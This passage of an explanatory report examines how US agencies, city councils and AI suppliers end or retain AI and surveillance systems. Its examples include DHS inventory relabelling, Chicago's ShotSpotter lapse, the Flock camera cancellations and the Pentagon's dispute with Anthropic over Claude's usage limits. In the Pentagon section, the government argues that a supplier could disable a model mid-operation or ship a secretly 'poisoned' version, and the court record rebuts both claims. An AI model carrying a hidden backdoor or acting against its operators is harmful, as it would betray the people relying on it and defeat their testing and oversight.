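The 2025 inventories contained 445 high-impact uses. According to *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a tally built from OMB's data, the Department of Veterans Affairs had 215 of them, the Justice Department 114 and DHS 55. Only two of the Department of Health and Human Services' 447 uses were high-impact.

In the same tally, 16 of the 445 had an established appeal process. Agencies were still developing one for 78, considered it inapplicable to 34 and gave no answer for 317. Many of the missing answers are legitimate, because the questions did not apply to uses still in development or on trial. Brookings avoided this problem by counting only deployed high-impact uses, and found that more than 85 per cent lacked some of the required information.

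After the deadline, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done, and its report, *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, describes very different responses. The Department of Labor said it had applied all the practices and had paused or ended every use that fell short, but did not say how many. Veterans Affairs completed all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It also retired four others or moved them back to development.

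Other agencies' statements did not quite match their inventories. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the monitoring plans were unfinished and that no independent review had been completed. The State Department said it had decommissioned nothing, but its inventory listed a high-impact use, which had been a pilot earlier in the year, as retired. GSA said it had not needed to end any uses, but outsiders could not check this because its inventory did not classify uses by risk.

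The table combines these results with the inventory that DHS published in July. It includes only uses that the news reports or inventories identify or count, so the true totals may be higher.

| Outcome | Known uses | Agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Reported as compliant | 91 | Veterans Affairs 90, Labor 1 |
| Waived | 1 | Energy |
| Relabelled as not high-impact | 5 | Energy 2, Environmental Protection Agency 1, DHS 2 |
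| Retired or moved back to development | 4 | Veterans Affairs |
| Moved back to a pilot | 1 | DHS |
| Retired | 4 | DHS 3, State 1 |

The 91 reports of compliance come from the agencies themselves, 90 of them from one department. The single waiver is odd because the Energy Department granted it for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that did not need one, since the department did not class the tool as high-impact. A waiver requires a risk assessment, a public justification and a yearly review. Waivers may be scarce because agencies were complying, or because officials can avoid most of that work by relabelling a tool.

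Some relabelling was probably right. The Energy Department's two uses were versions of Copilot, Microsoft's general office assistant, at another laboratory, and few people's rights depend on those. Relabelling had begun well before the deadline. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that 32 had lost their high-risk label and eight had gained it. The 32 included nine Justice Department tools for law enforcement, and agencies cited the "principal basis" test for over half of the 32.

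### A licence plate reader and the pilot exemption

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of DHS, began using a tool called License Plate Capture and Analysis in September 2025. Vought's list of presumed high-impact uses includes tracking private vehicles over time in public spaces, and DHS labelled the tool high-impact. In the January 2026 inventory, every answer about the tool's safeguards was "in progress".

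ICE had until 3 April to finish the work, get a waiver from the department's chief AI officer or stop using the tool. DHS published nothing at the deadline. Its July inventory update listed the tool as a pilot, ten months after it went live, and ICE had deleted the answers about safeguards. It gave no reason for the change, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026).

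If ICE cut the tool back to a small, temporary trial with the chief AI officer's approval, the change was lawful. Readers cannot tell from the inventory whether it did, because the inventory does not show how many cameras or officers were involved, when the trial would end, or whether ICE had stopped using the tool at any point between April and July. Labeling the tool a "pilot" removed the duty to meet the minimum practices, and the public record became shorter as a result.

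### Homeland Security and the other late agencies

DHS had a partial excuse for missing the deadline, because a lapse in funding had restricted its work for more than 50 days. But agencies had a year's notice, and the earlier memo had required much the same since March 2024. As of January, ICE had not finished an impact assessment or set up an appeal process for Mobile Fortify, an app that officers use to identify people from photographs and fingerprints. The app was still in use after the deadline.

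The July inventory filled in most of the missing information on high-impact uses. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, asked what had happened with those systems since April. Under the rule, any use without the safeguards should have been off during those months unless it had a waiver or was a genuine pilot.

DHS also retired three high-impact uses. The most significant was ICE's "Hurricane Score", which ICE had used since February 2019 to rate from one to five how likely a person was to abscond while their immigration case was pending. The other two were a tool for screening job applications and a Coast Guard system for spotting people in distress in the water. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that the Hurricane Score had not helped ICE as intended. The OMB rule may also have played a part, since ICE would have had to justify the score in an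 impact assessment to keep using it.

DHS also changed which uses it labelled high-impact. Customs and Border Protection removed the label from a mobile identity tool for travellers without explaining why, and erased its earlier answers about safeguards. DHS also removed the label from a visa database with face recognition, but explained that staff used it only as an advanced search function. It added the label to one airport security tool.

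A new DHS directive took effect in September. FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) reports that it keeps a ban on improper large-scale surveillance but lets the chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including the bans. Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, objected that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". A waiver must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so the officer cannot use one to avoid complying with M-25-21. But Bowman found no requirement to notify Congress or the public of a waiver, and no expiry date.

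Outside reviewers have disagreed about DHS's openness. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that the GAO, Congress's audit office, found the required information in the January inventory, although the entries reveal little about how well the enforcement tools perform. In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford judged in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (2026) that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards. An agency can fill in every field and still be far from compliant, because "in progress" is a valid answer.

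The Justice Department has twice as many high-impact uses as DHS and over a quarter of the government's total. It had not posted an update when FedScoop did its survey, and neither had the departments of Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services. It is unclear whether they later finished the work, obtained waivers or switched anything off.

The Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses of AI by the deadline. In September, its inspector general concluded that the agency needed better classifications and an AI governance board, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

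Central guidance may also shrink the high-impact category. Vought's list includes screening job applicants, but in August the government's personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate applicants probably does not count as high-impact. One memo like this could exempt similar tools in every agency. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) describes the advice as an attempt to ease the use of AI in federal hiring.

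### Can agencies police themselves?

The case against self-policing rests on officials' incentives. M-25-21 tells agencies to let officials "at the lowest appropriate level" accept the risks of a system, and encourages agencies to choose people who are accountable for the programme's results. The official who decides whether a tool is safe enough may therefore have targets that depend on it. During Robodebt, department heads and lawyers had the facts and the power to stop the scheme, but they protected it.

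Defenders of self-policing also have a good argument. OMB rejected a fixed list of risky AI in 2024 because risk depends heavily on how an agency uses a system. A regulator with a small staff could hardly test hundreds of systems, many of which handle confidential records. Officials who work with a tool can notice a fault early and stop the tool the same day. Veterans Affairs pulled back four high-impact uses in spring 2026, and the secretary of Australia's employment department paused unlawful penalties without waiting for a court.

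But insiders also need time and staff to use what they know. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that in October an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of staff cuts. M-25-21 requires suitable human oversight for high-impact AI, so if the official is right, the department must switch off any high-impact use it can no longer supervise.

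Agencies' inside knowledge best justifies letting them test and monitor their own systems. It does much less to justify letting them decide alone whether a system counts as high-impact, whether it is a pilot and whether the deadline applies. Without needing ICE's code or data, reporters compared two public inventories and found that a working licence plate reader had been relisted as a pilot, without its earlier safeguard entries. OMB could make the same comparison for every agency, and unlike the reporters it can demand the documents and order the system off.

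## US cities: council votes, contract renewals and police surveillance

Federal agencies must meet conditions when they decide to buy or renew an AI product. American cities have used these decisions to get rid of police surveillance systems. They can also pass laws that ban a tool or require the council's consent before a department acquires one. A law can bind future officials, unlike a purchasing decision, but cities appear to have ended many more systems by cancelling contracts or letting them expire than by passing laws.

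### Approval ordinances and facial recognition bans

In May 2019, San Francisco passed an ordinance that required city departments to get approval from the board of supervisors, the city's legislature, before acquiring surveillance technology, and banned them from using facial recognition. The ban covers the police and other city departments but not businesses, private individuals or federal agencies at airports and ports, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Use of facial recognition technology banned in San Francisco*.

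The ban changed little for the police at first. They had tried facial recognition between 2013 and 2017 but were not using it when the ordinance passed, according to TechRadar's *San Francisco has banned police from using facial recognition*. The supervisors' debate that day focused on the burden the new rules would place on departments. Catherine Stefani, a former prosecutor who cast the only vote against, worried about "politicizing these decisions". A member of a residents' group, Stop Crime SF, told a hearing that the ordinance would add costly bureaucracy without making anyone safer, KQED reported.

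Boston and Portland later passed similar bans, and Santa Cruz banned predictive policing, in which software forecasts crime from past records. The New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Slowing Down Artificial Intelligence in Policing* (2026) reports that the Los Angeles police dropped two predictive programmes after audits and public criticism.

Some police forces evaded the bans by asking other forces to run facial recognition searches for them. The Washington Post found that San Francisco's police had made at least five such requests, through a regional intelligence centre and the police in neighbouring Daly City, according to Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others*. None produced a match. Police in Austin, Texas, made at least 13 requests after their city's 2020 ban, as FindBiometrics' *Police Circumvent FRT Bans by Asking Neighbors for Help* reports.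 These numbers are small for several years of police work, so the bans probably kept use low, but reporters could count only the requests that appeared in police documents.

Other cities have openly relaxed their restrictions. New Orleans banned facial recognition in 2020, and its council allowed it again for violent crimes in 2022. In March 2024 San Francisco's voters loosened the approval rule, letting police start using a new surveillance technology and submit a policy for it within a year. The board can still object, but by then the system is already in use.

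### Chicago: a mayor declines to renew

ShotSpotter is a network of microphones used to detect gunfire. An algorithm flags sounds that resemble shots, and the system calculates their location from the time and angle at which they reached different sensors. An employee of the supplier, SoundThinking, then listens to the recording and decides whether to alert the police. Chicago had more than 2,000 sensors in 12 police districts on the South and West Sides, where most residents are Black or Latino.

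Chicago signed a three-year, $33 million contract for ShotSpotter in August 2018. It held no tender and instead reused the terms of a contract awarded by Louisville, Kentucky. In December 2020, eight months before the contract expired, the city extended it to August 2023 at the police department's request. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), the first official analysis of what the alerts had led to, came out five days after the original expiry date. By extending early, the city gave up the chance to consider those results before committing to two more years.

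Brandon Johnson promised during his campaign for mayor to end the contract. In February 2024 his office said he would extend it through the summer and then let it lapse, WBEZ (2024) reported. The city council tried twice to stop him. In May it voted 34–14 for an order requiring a council vote before the sensors left any ward, but Johnson ignored the order without consequence. On 18 September, four days before the shutdown, it voted 33–14 to let the police superintendent, Larry Snelling, sign a contract with SoundThinking himself.

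Neither vote kept the system running. According to WTTW News' *City Council Votes 33-14 to Again Rebuke Mayor Brandon Johnson’s Decision*, the council can set money aside in the budget and direct officials to seek bids. But the executive signs contracts, and department heads cannot bypass the city's procurement office. Snelling supported ShotSpotter, but the mayor had appointed him and could fire him. Supporters talked of asking a judge to enforce the ordinance, but the council had no lawyer of its own.

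Johnson first said he would veto the September ordinance but later let it stand. His office told CBS News that a veto was unnecessary because nobody could enforce the measure. The council could also have overridden a veto, according to WTTW News' *Johnson Won’t Veto City Council’s Rebuke of His Decision to Scrap ShotSpotter* (2024). By then the system had been off for more than two weeks. The mayor had the easier task throughout because he could end ShotSpotter by not signing a new contract, while the council majority needed his administration to sign one.

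### What the Chicago evidence showed

The mayor called the system unreliable. The inspector general found that police responded to 50,176 alerts between January 2020 and May 2021 and recorded evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 cases, or 9.1 per cent. Some of the other alerts may have been real gunfire, because officers can miss shell casings after the gunman has left. Excluding the roughly 8,300 alerts for which police recorded no outcome, the share is still only 10.9 per cent. An analysis published by Type Investigations (2024) found that the system had also routinely failed to detect shootings in its coverage area.

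The police countered, with good reason, that residents often don't call 911. The inspector general cites a study of Washington, DC, in which only 12.4 per cent of shooting incidents led to a 911 call about gunfire. In August 2024 Chicago officers went to the scene of a murder solely because of a ShotSpotter alert, according to Hecke (2026), in *Chicago voters to weigh in on restoring gunshot-detection technology*.

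Research on Chicago and Kansas City supports part of this case. The criminologist Eric Piza and his colleagues found that ShotSpotter helped police respond faster, locate victims and recover evidence. It did not increase arrests and convictions for gun crimes or reduce those crimes, according to the Chicago Justice Project's *What does the science say about ShotSpotter?* (2024).

Faster responses to gunfire also seem to have slowed down other police work. In *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, Topper and Ferrazares (2026) measured this by using the different dates on which Chicago's police districts got ShotSpotter. Once a district had it, dispatchers took 22 per cent longer to send officers to 911 calls unrelated to gunfire, and officers arrived 13 per cent later. The probability of an arrest on those calls fell by 9 per cent. These findings complicate the 8th District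 Police Council's argument, in its *Public Comment on the Future of ShotSpotter* (2024), that the system should be kept because the city was losing officers. A short-staffed force benefits from knowing where shots came from, but it also has the fewest officers to spare for thousands of alerts that turn up nothing.

The post-shutdown figures are weaker evidence than either side has suggested. The UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* reported that emergency response times in former ShotSpotter areas fell by an average of 4.2 minutes. SoundThinking objected in *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* that the analysis had no written method and did not account for the seasons. The analysis also left out responses to gunfire, which ShotSpotter was supposed to speed up. Robert Vargas, who wrote the analysis, told the council that a single before-and-after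 comparison "cannot carry that weight", according to ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago's search for ShotSpotter replacement stalls amid delays from Procurement Department*. He added that the predicted catastrophe of slower responses and more deaths had not happened.

He seems to be right. WTTW News' *Chicago to Test New Gunshot Detection System* (2026) reports that homicides fell by about 29 per cent across Chicago in 2025 and by about 32 per cent in the areas that had lost their sensors. Something other than ShotSpotter's removal probably caused most of the fall, but the areas without sensors did no worse than the city as a whole.

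### Two years without a replacement

Chicago stopped using ShotSpotter without deciding whether it wanted gunshot detection. The city's 2025 budget added nearly $10 million for police and emergency technology, including acoustic detection. A member of the mayor's working group told Daley and Blaisdell that the group wanted a gunshot detection system, but not ShotSpotter as it then operated. In August 2025 the city settled a class action by agreeing that an alert alone does not justify stopping or searching someone, according to *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper on responsibility for AI. That limit would protect residents if the city resumed using the technology.

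Nine firms, including SoundThinking, bid to supply a new system. In October 2026 the city's procurement chief announced a trial in six districts. She halted it in November after council members protested, and said the city would test several firms' products instead of one. By then nearly 72 per cent of voters had backed a replacement in a non-binding ballot.

Opinion in the city is more mixed than that result suggests. In a September poll of 1,108 adults, 69 per cent expected gunshot detection to bring the police faster, but 59 per cent expected false reports and 52 per cent expected more unjustified arrests. Black and Latino respondents were more supportive than white ones, according to WTTW News' *New Survey Finds Support for Gunshot Detection System* (2026), which complicates Johnson's argument that ShotSpotter led to the overpolicing of Black and Latino neighbourhoods.

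On 18 November the council gave the procurement chief 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay (Lum, 2026, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*). The chief could satisfy that demand with an explanation, so the council still cannot force a contract.

### The wave of Flock cancellations

Flock Safety supplies cameras that photograph passing vehicles and use machine vision to read their licence plates. Police can search these records through Flock's platform, often along with records from cameras in other places.

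In February 2026 Michigan Public (2026) counted at least 30 localities that had deactivated their Flock cameras or cancelled contracts since the start of 2025. By 22 October 2026 the Institute for Justice (2026), a legal campaign group that is suing two cities over such cameras, had listed 284 local governments that cancelled plate-reader contracts over the same period. Its list covers all suppliers, though most entries involve Flock, and leaves out places that only paused their cameras or changed supplier. The number is approximate because Newburgh, New York, appears to be listed twice and some of the contracts do not expire until 2027.

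Flock told TechSpot (2026) that more than 5,000 communities use its products and that new city partnerships had outnumbered non-renewals by about ten to one in 2026.

Much of the early opposition came from fear that immigration authorities could use the data. Illinois law bars sharing licence plate data for immigration or reproductive health investigations, but a state audit found in August 2025 that US Customs and Border Protection had obtained Illinois data from Flock. Later cancellations had many other causes. *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras* (Lee, 2026) reports that Mountain View, California, voted unanimously to end its contract after unauthorised access to its data. Chesterton, Indiana, cancelled after appointing a prosecutor to investigate possible misuse by a former police officer, and a county in Missouri cancelled because Flock's representatives missed a meeting.

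The cancellations may also encourage one another. Richmond's mayor said the cameras were "less useful" now that other local governments had stopped using them. The Institute for Justice's list shows how many different officials can end a system:

| Means | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Early termination | Midland, Texas: unanimous council vote | Flock gets 60 days' notice |
| Non-renewal | Richmond, Virginia: mayor's decision | Contract ends in July 2027 |
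| Removal from the budget | Caledonia, Wisconsin: village board vote | The 2027 money goes to other police uses |
| Loss of state funding | Plano, Texas: governor's order to state agencies | City disabled the cameras |
| Loss of the site | Panama City, Florida: state ruling against cameras on the right of way | City ended the contract |

### Evanston: a cancelled contract and working cameras

Evanston, a suburb of Chicago, deactivated its 19 Flock cameras on 26 August 2025 and gave the company a month's notice. In its announcement, the City of Evanston (2025) cited the state audit and Flock's admission that it had run a pilot with federal users without setting up separate permissions to comply with local rules. Evanston's police could still search other agencies' data on the network until the notice expired on 26 September.

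Flock confirmed the deactivation but rejected the termination as unfounded. The city could have had to pay $145,500 for the remaining years of the contract, according to *City could be on the hook for $145,500* (2025), a page on the campaign site Ban the Cams. By 8 September Flock had taken down 15 of the 18 fixed cameras. It then put all 15 back, apparently without the city's permission. Evanston sent a cease-and-desist order and covered the cameras in plastic. Flock said in a statement that it hoped to resume the partnership but did not explain the reinstallation, according to the Evanston RoundTable's *City covers Flock cameras while waiting for removal*.

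A contract gives a city the use of a service in return for payment, but ending it does not give the city control over the supplier's cameras. In a dispute elsewhere over cameras that stayed on, a critic told The Record that the city had no "mechanism for controlling when the devices are on". Verona, Wisconsin, had the same problem with three cameras its council had voted to stop using, and covered them with bin bags. Flock had told city employees not to remove the cameras, and one of its staff was unsure whether the company could disable them remotely, according to emails obtained by 404 Media.

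Some of this may be poor administration rather than defiance. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, Flock installed two cameras after the city had ordered all of them down, and blamed an old work order. The city ended the contract anyway in December 2025, Cambridge Day (2025) reported. Whatever the reason, a city that wants its cameras off needs a contract that lets its own staff disconnect them and sets a date for removal. It also needs terms for the data, because covering a camera does not delete old records. South Windsor, Connecticut, voted to remove its cameras and purge their data.

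Microphones are harder to cover. Daley and Blaisdell note earlier reports that ShotSpotter sensors go on listening for gunfire after a city's contract expires.

### The police case for keeping the cameras

The Daily Herald explains that police departments value plate readers because the devices can follow a stolen car, a missing person or a suspect across city boundaries. Without them, a detective may have to ask each neighbouring force for help. *Growing number of cities getting rid of flock cameras* (Stieber, 2026) reports that Tempe, Arizona, acknowledged that its cameras had helped the police even as it switched them off.

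Supporters can also argue that better contract terms would resolve many of the complaints, which concern Flock's handling of data. Arlington Heights, Illinois, approved a new contract that penalizes Flock if it misuses local data. In July 2026 the Los Angeles police said they would not renew with Flock, but less than a week later they were negotiating stronger privacy protections with the company, Fortune (2026) reported. Denver replaced Flock with another supplier, Axon, according to Breached.company (2026), so its police can keep reading license plates.

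Better terms would not satisfy people who object to any record of innocent drivers' movements. Englewood, Colorado, cancelled Flock and also rejected Axon. Albany, California, turned down a smaller network from Motorola three days before its Flock contract expired (Aleksey, 2026, *Flock is out*).

### What a renewal date can and cannot do

When a contract comes up for renewal, the system stops unless somebody acts to continue it. Opponents need not prove that it is unlawful or persuade a regulator to intervene. In Evanston the supplier claimed payment for the contract's remaining years, but at renewal there are none left to claim for. The renewal date is public, so residents can organise and officials can collect evidence beforehand. On 2 December 2026 the council president in Columbus, Ohio, announced that the city would let its Flock contract expire on 25 December, according to Focal News'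 *Columbus City Council Closes Door on Flock License Plate Reader Contract* (2026).

These advantages depend on officials using the expiry date to decide whether to keep the system. Chicago extended ShotSpotter in 2020 before the inspector general had published anything about it. Waiting for expiry can also leave a distrusted system running, in Richmond's case for up to nine months after the mayor's announcement. A lapse also does not prevent the next mayor from buying the same product. El Paso, Texas, addressed that risk in September 2026, when it shut down its 150 cameras and barred officials from deploying more without council approval.

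A system that an agency builds for itself has no contract to renew. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions trained its own model for benefit advances, so no expiring contract ever required a minister to decide whether to keep it. A city's police could run their own scoring software for years on the ordinary staff budget. A lapsed contract also doesn't prevent police from using a system that belongs to someone else. The city of Newburgh has given up its cameras, but the neighbouring town of the same name still has them, and San Francisco's police asked Daly City to run searches that they could not run themselves.

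Councils could close much of this gap by approving every surveillance system, whoever built it, for only a fixed period, and by applying the same rule to searches that other agencies run for their police.

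## The Pentagon and Anthropic: a supplier's limits, a president's order and a judge

Evanston's supplier resisted when the city tried to get rid of its system. Anthropic, by contrast, tried in early 2026 to stop the US military from using its AI model, Claude, for two purposes. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted no limits except the law. President Donald Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. In August a judge in California ruled that the government's measures were "illegal and baseless", but in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of the company under a different statute.

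### The two excluded uses

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed and relies mostly on facts that neither side disputed. Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, conduct offensive cyber operations and do some intelligence collection. They always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human control.

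The department worked under these limits without calling them a security risk. It granted Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, while negotiating over a new platform called GenAI.mil, it told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the department to put similar wording into all its AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

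The government held that elected leaders and their appointees decide how the military fights, within the law, and that a company's terms of service should not add further limits. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only brief supporting the government in the appeals court, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argues that it cannot expect to become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

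Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that the department makes military decisions and said the company had never objected to a particular operation. He said the limit on lethal autonomous warfare was needed because Claude could not yet carry it out reliably and a mistake could have grave consequences. He defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that AI makes possible forms of it that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

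Amodei's first reason is a judgement about a product, which its maker is well placed to give, although the department also tests the models. His second is about what the law ought to forbid. The government has the stronger argument on that point, because Congress can change the law and a company has no mandate to. But under "all lawful uses" the department would be the first to decide what was lawful, often in secret. "Veto" also describes having to ask the company for permission in real time much better than it describes a fixed limit that the department knows about before it signs and can avoid by buying elsewhere.

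### The ultimatum and the order

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept the department's wording. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

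The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He issued the order in a social media post that cited no statute. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

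Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March under two laws. The first, Section 3252 of Title 10, lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems to reduce the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines the risk more broadly. On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems.

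Civilian agencies moved much faster. The court's order describes what they did within about a week:

| Agency | Action |
|---|---|
| General Services Administration | Suspended all Anthropic models on USAi, an AI service for agencies |
| Office of Personnel Management | Blocked access to Claude |
| Treasury | Removed Anthropic's models from its systems |
| Homeland Security | Ordered firewall blocks for all staff |
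| Veterans Affairs | Suspended access "until further guidance" |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Refused to authorise a Claude model and prohibited its use |
| National Nuclear Security Administration | Paused work it funded that used Claude |

This halt spread across a government faster than any described so far. Some US agencies acted within hours of a social media post, whereas Australian officials kept averaging incomes for years after their own lawyers' warning. Claude's performance had little to do with the speed. Outside the contract negotiations, Anthropic had heard only praise from its government customers. The order ended office use at once but allowed up to six more months of military use, even though the government said the danger lay in military use.

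### Two lawsuits and a changing argument

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts because only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review a decision under the 2018 act. Its other claims went to Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco.

On 26 March Lin suspended the president's order, Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings and the Section 3252 designation while the case continued. The injunction did not require the department to use Anthropic's products or prevent it from switching to another supplier (Lin, 2026). Lin wrote that if the chain of command was the concern, the department "could just stop using Claude" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*). Michael called her decision "a disgrace" and said it contained dozens of factual errors.

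On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. This left one designation suspended and the other, based on the same dispute, in force.

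The government's main factual claim in San Francisco was that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation, as Michael had written on 2 March. Anthropic answered with evidence, which the government did not dispute, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the department's systems. Government lawyers then argued that the real danger was a future version that Anthropic had secretly "poisoned". Lin replied that the department tests every new model and decides when to install it.

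Emails released during the case also weakened the government's position. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. At a July hearing, Lin said the record had "gotten worse for the government", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026).

### What the judge barred in August

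On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She gave four main grounds:

- **Free speech.** The government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids. Michael's memo had itself cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".
- **Due process.** Under the Fifth Amendment, the company should have had notice and a chance to respond before it lost the right to compete for federal work.
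- **The limits of Section 3252.** Openly insisting on contract terms is not covert sabotage by an adversary. The department had also shown no sign of considering milder measures, and the wrong official had written the risk assessment. Lin found the decision arbitrary and its stated reasons apparently a pretext.
- **Agencies' lack of authority.** Nine agencies, including the Pentagon, Treasury and Homeland Security, had issued orders against Anthropic that no law authorised.

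The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to stop military contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated business.

Lin held that Anthropic was entitled to have Hegseth's directive and the Section 3252 designation annulled, and to a permanent injunction barring agencies from carrying out the president's order. The injunction is directed at agencies because Trump was not a party to the case. She refused the government's request to delay it by seven days.

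The injunction bars agencies from dropping Claude in obedience to the February order. They can still choose another supplier, reject Anthropic's terms or end a contract by the normal legal route. An agency could, for example, drop Claude because a competitor was cheaper.

Lin also rejected Anthropic's argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had not shown that he clearly lacked authority to give such an order. Her judgment therefore does not settle whether a president may end the government's use of a product. Trump's order failed because it was retaliation and gave the company no hearing. A president would be in a much stronger legal position if he let the supplier respond before ordering agencies to switch off a model over a documented safety failure.

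### The opposite ruling in Washington

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 act by two votes to one. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority thought the department had enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing.

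The case depended on how the judges read the 2018 act, which covers the risk that someone will "sabotage" a system or "otherwise manipulate" it in order to "deny" or disrupt its operation. Anthropic argued that these words imply bad intent. The majority read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging or controlling something and "deny" as declining to allow it. Under that reading, Anthropic's actions mattered regardless of its motives, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deceptive, subversive acts, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

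CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warns that ordinary licence terms could now get a supplier excluded. The majority's definitions seem to allow that, at least where the department considers the terms unreasonable, and most software licences restrict use in some way.

The two rulings partly concern different laws, and only Section 3252 requires an "adversary". But the D.C. Circuit also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims, which Lin had accepted on much the same facts. The Pentagon can therefore exclude Anthropic under the 2018 act, while Lin's injunction bars agencies from enforcing the president's wider order.

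Neither dispute is over. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

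In the California case, the government appealed the March injunction, but both sides agreed to put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The government was also expected to appeal the August judgment, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). It is unclear whether the government has done so.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

Microsoft had gone further than Anthropic in September 2025, when it cut off services that a foreign military was already using. On 6 August The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call had reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence agency, stored recordings of vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Much of the material was in a data centre in the Netherlands.

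Microsoft opened a review with outside lawyers. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, because Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. He said the reviewers had relied on Microsoft's business records and had not looked at the customer's data. The records supported parts of the press reports by showing use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft's other work for Israel, including cybersecurity, continued.

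The programme probably continued after the decision ended Microsoft's part in it. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved as much as 8,000 terabytes of data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, weeks before Microsoft acted. Its intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud. The newspaper did not establish that the data had arrived there, and Amazon did not respond to it.

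Microsoft also needed journalists' reporting to know where to look. An earlier review, published in May 2025, had found no evidence that the Israeli military used its technology to harm people in Gaza. The company acknowledged then that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers.

### What a supplier can stop

A supplier's power to stop a use depends largely on who runs the computers.

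| Arrangement | What the supplier can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's commercial Claude | Some harmful activity, as it happens | Individual requests, or the whole service |
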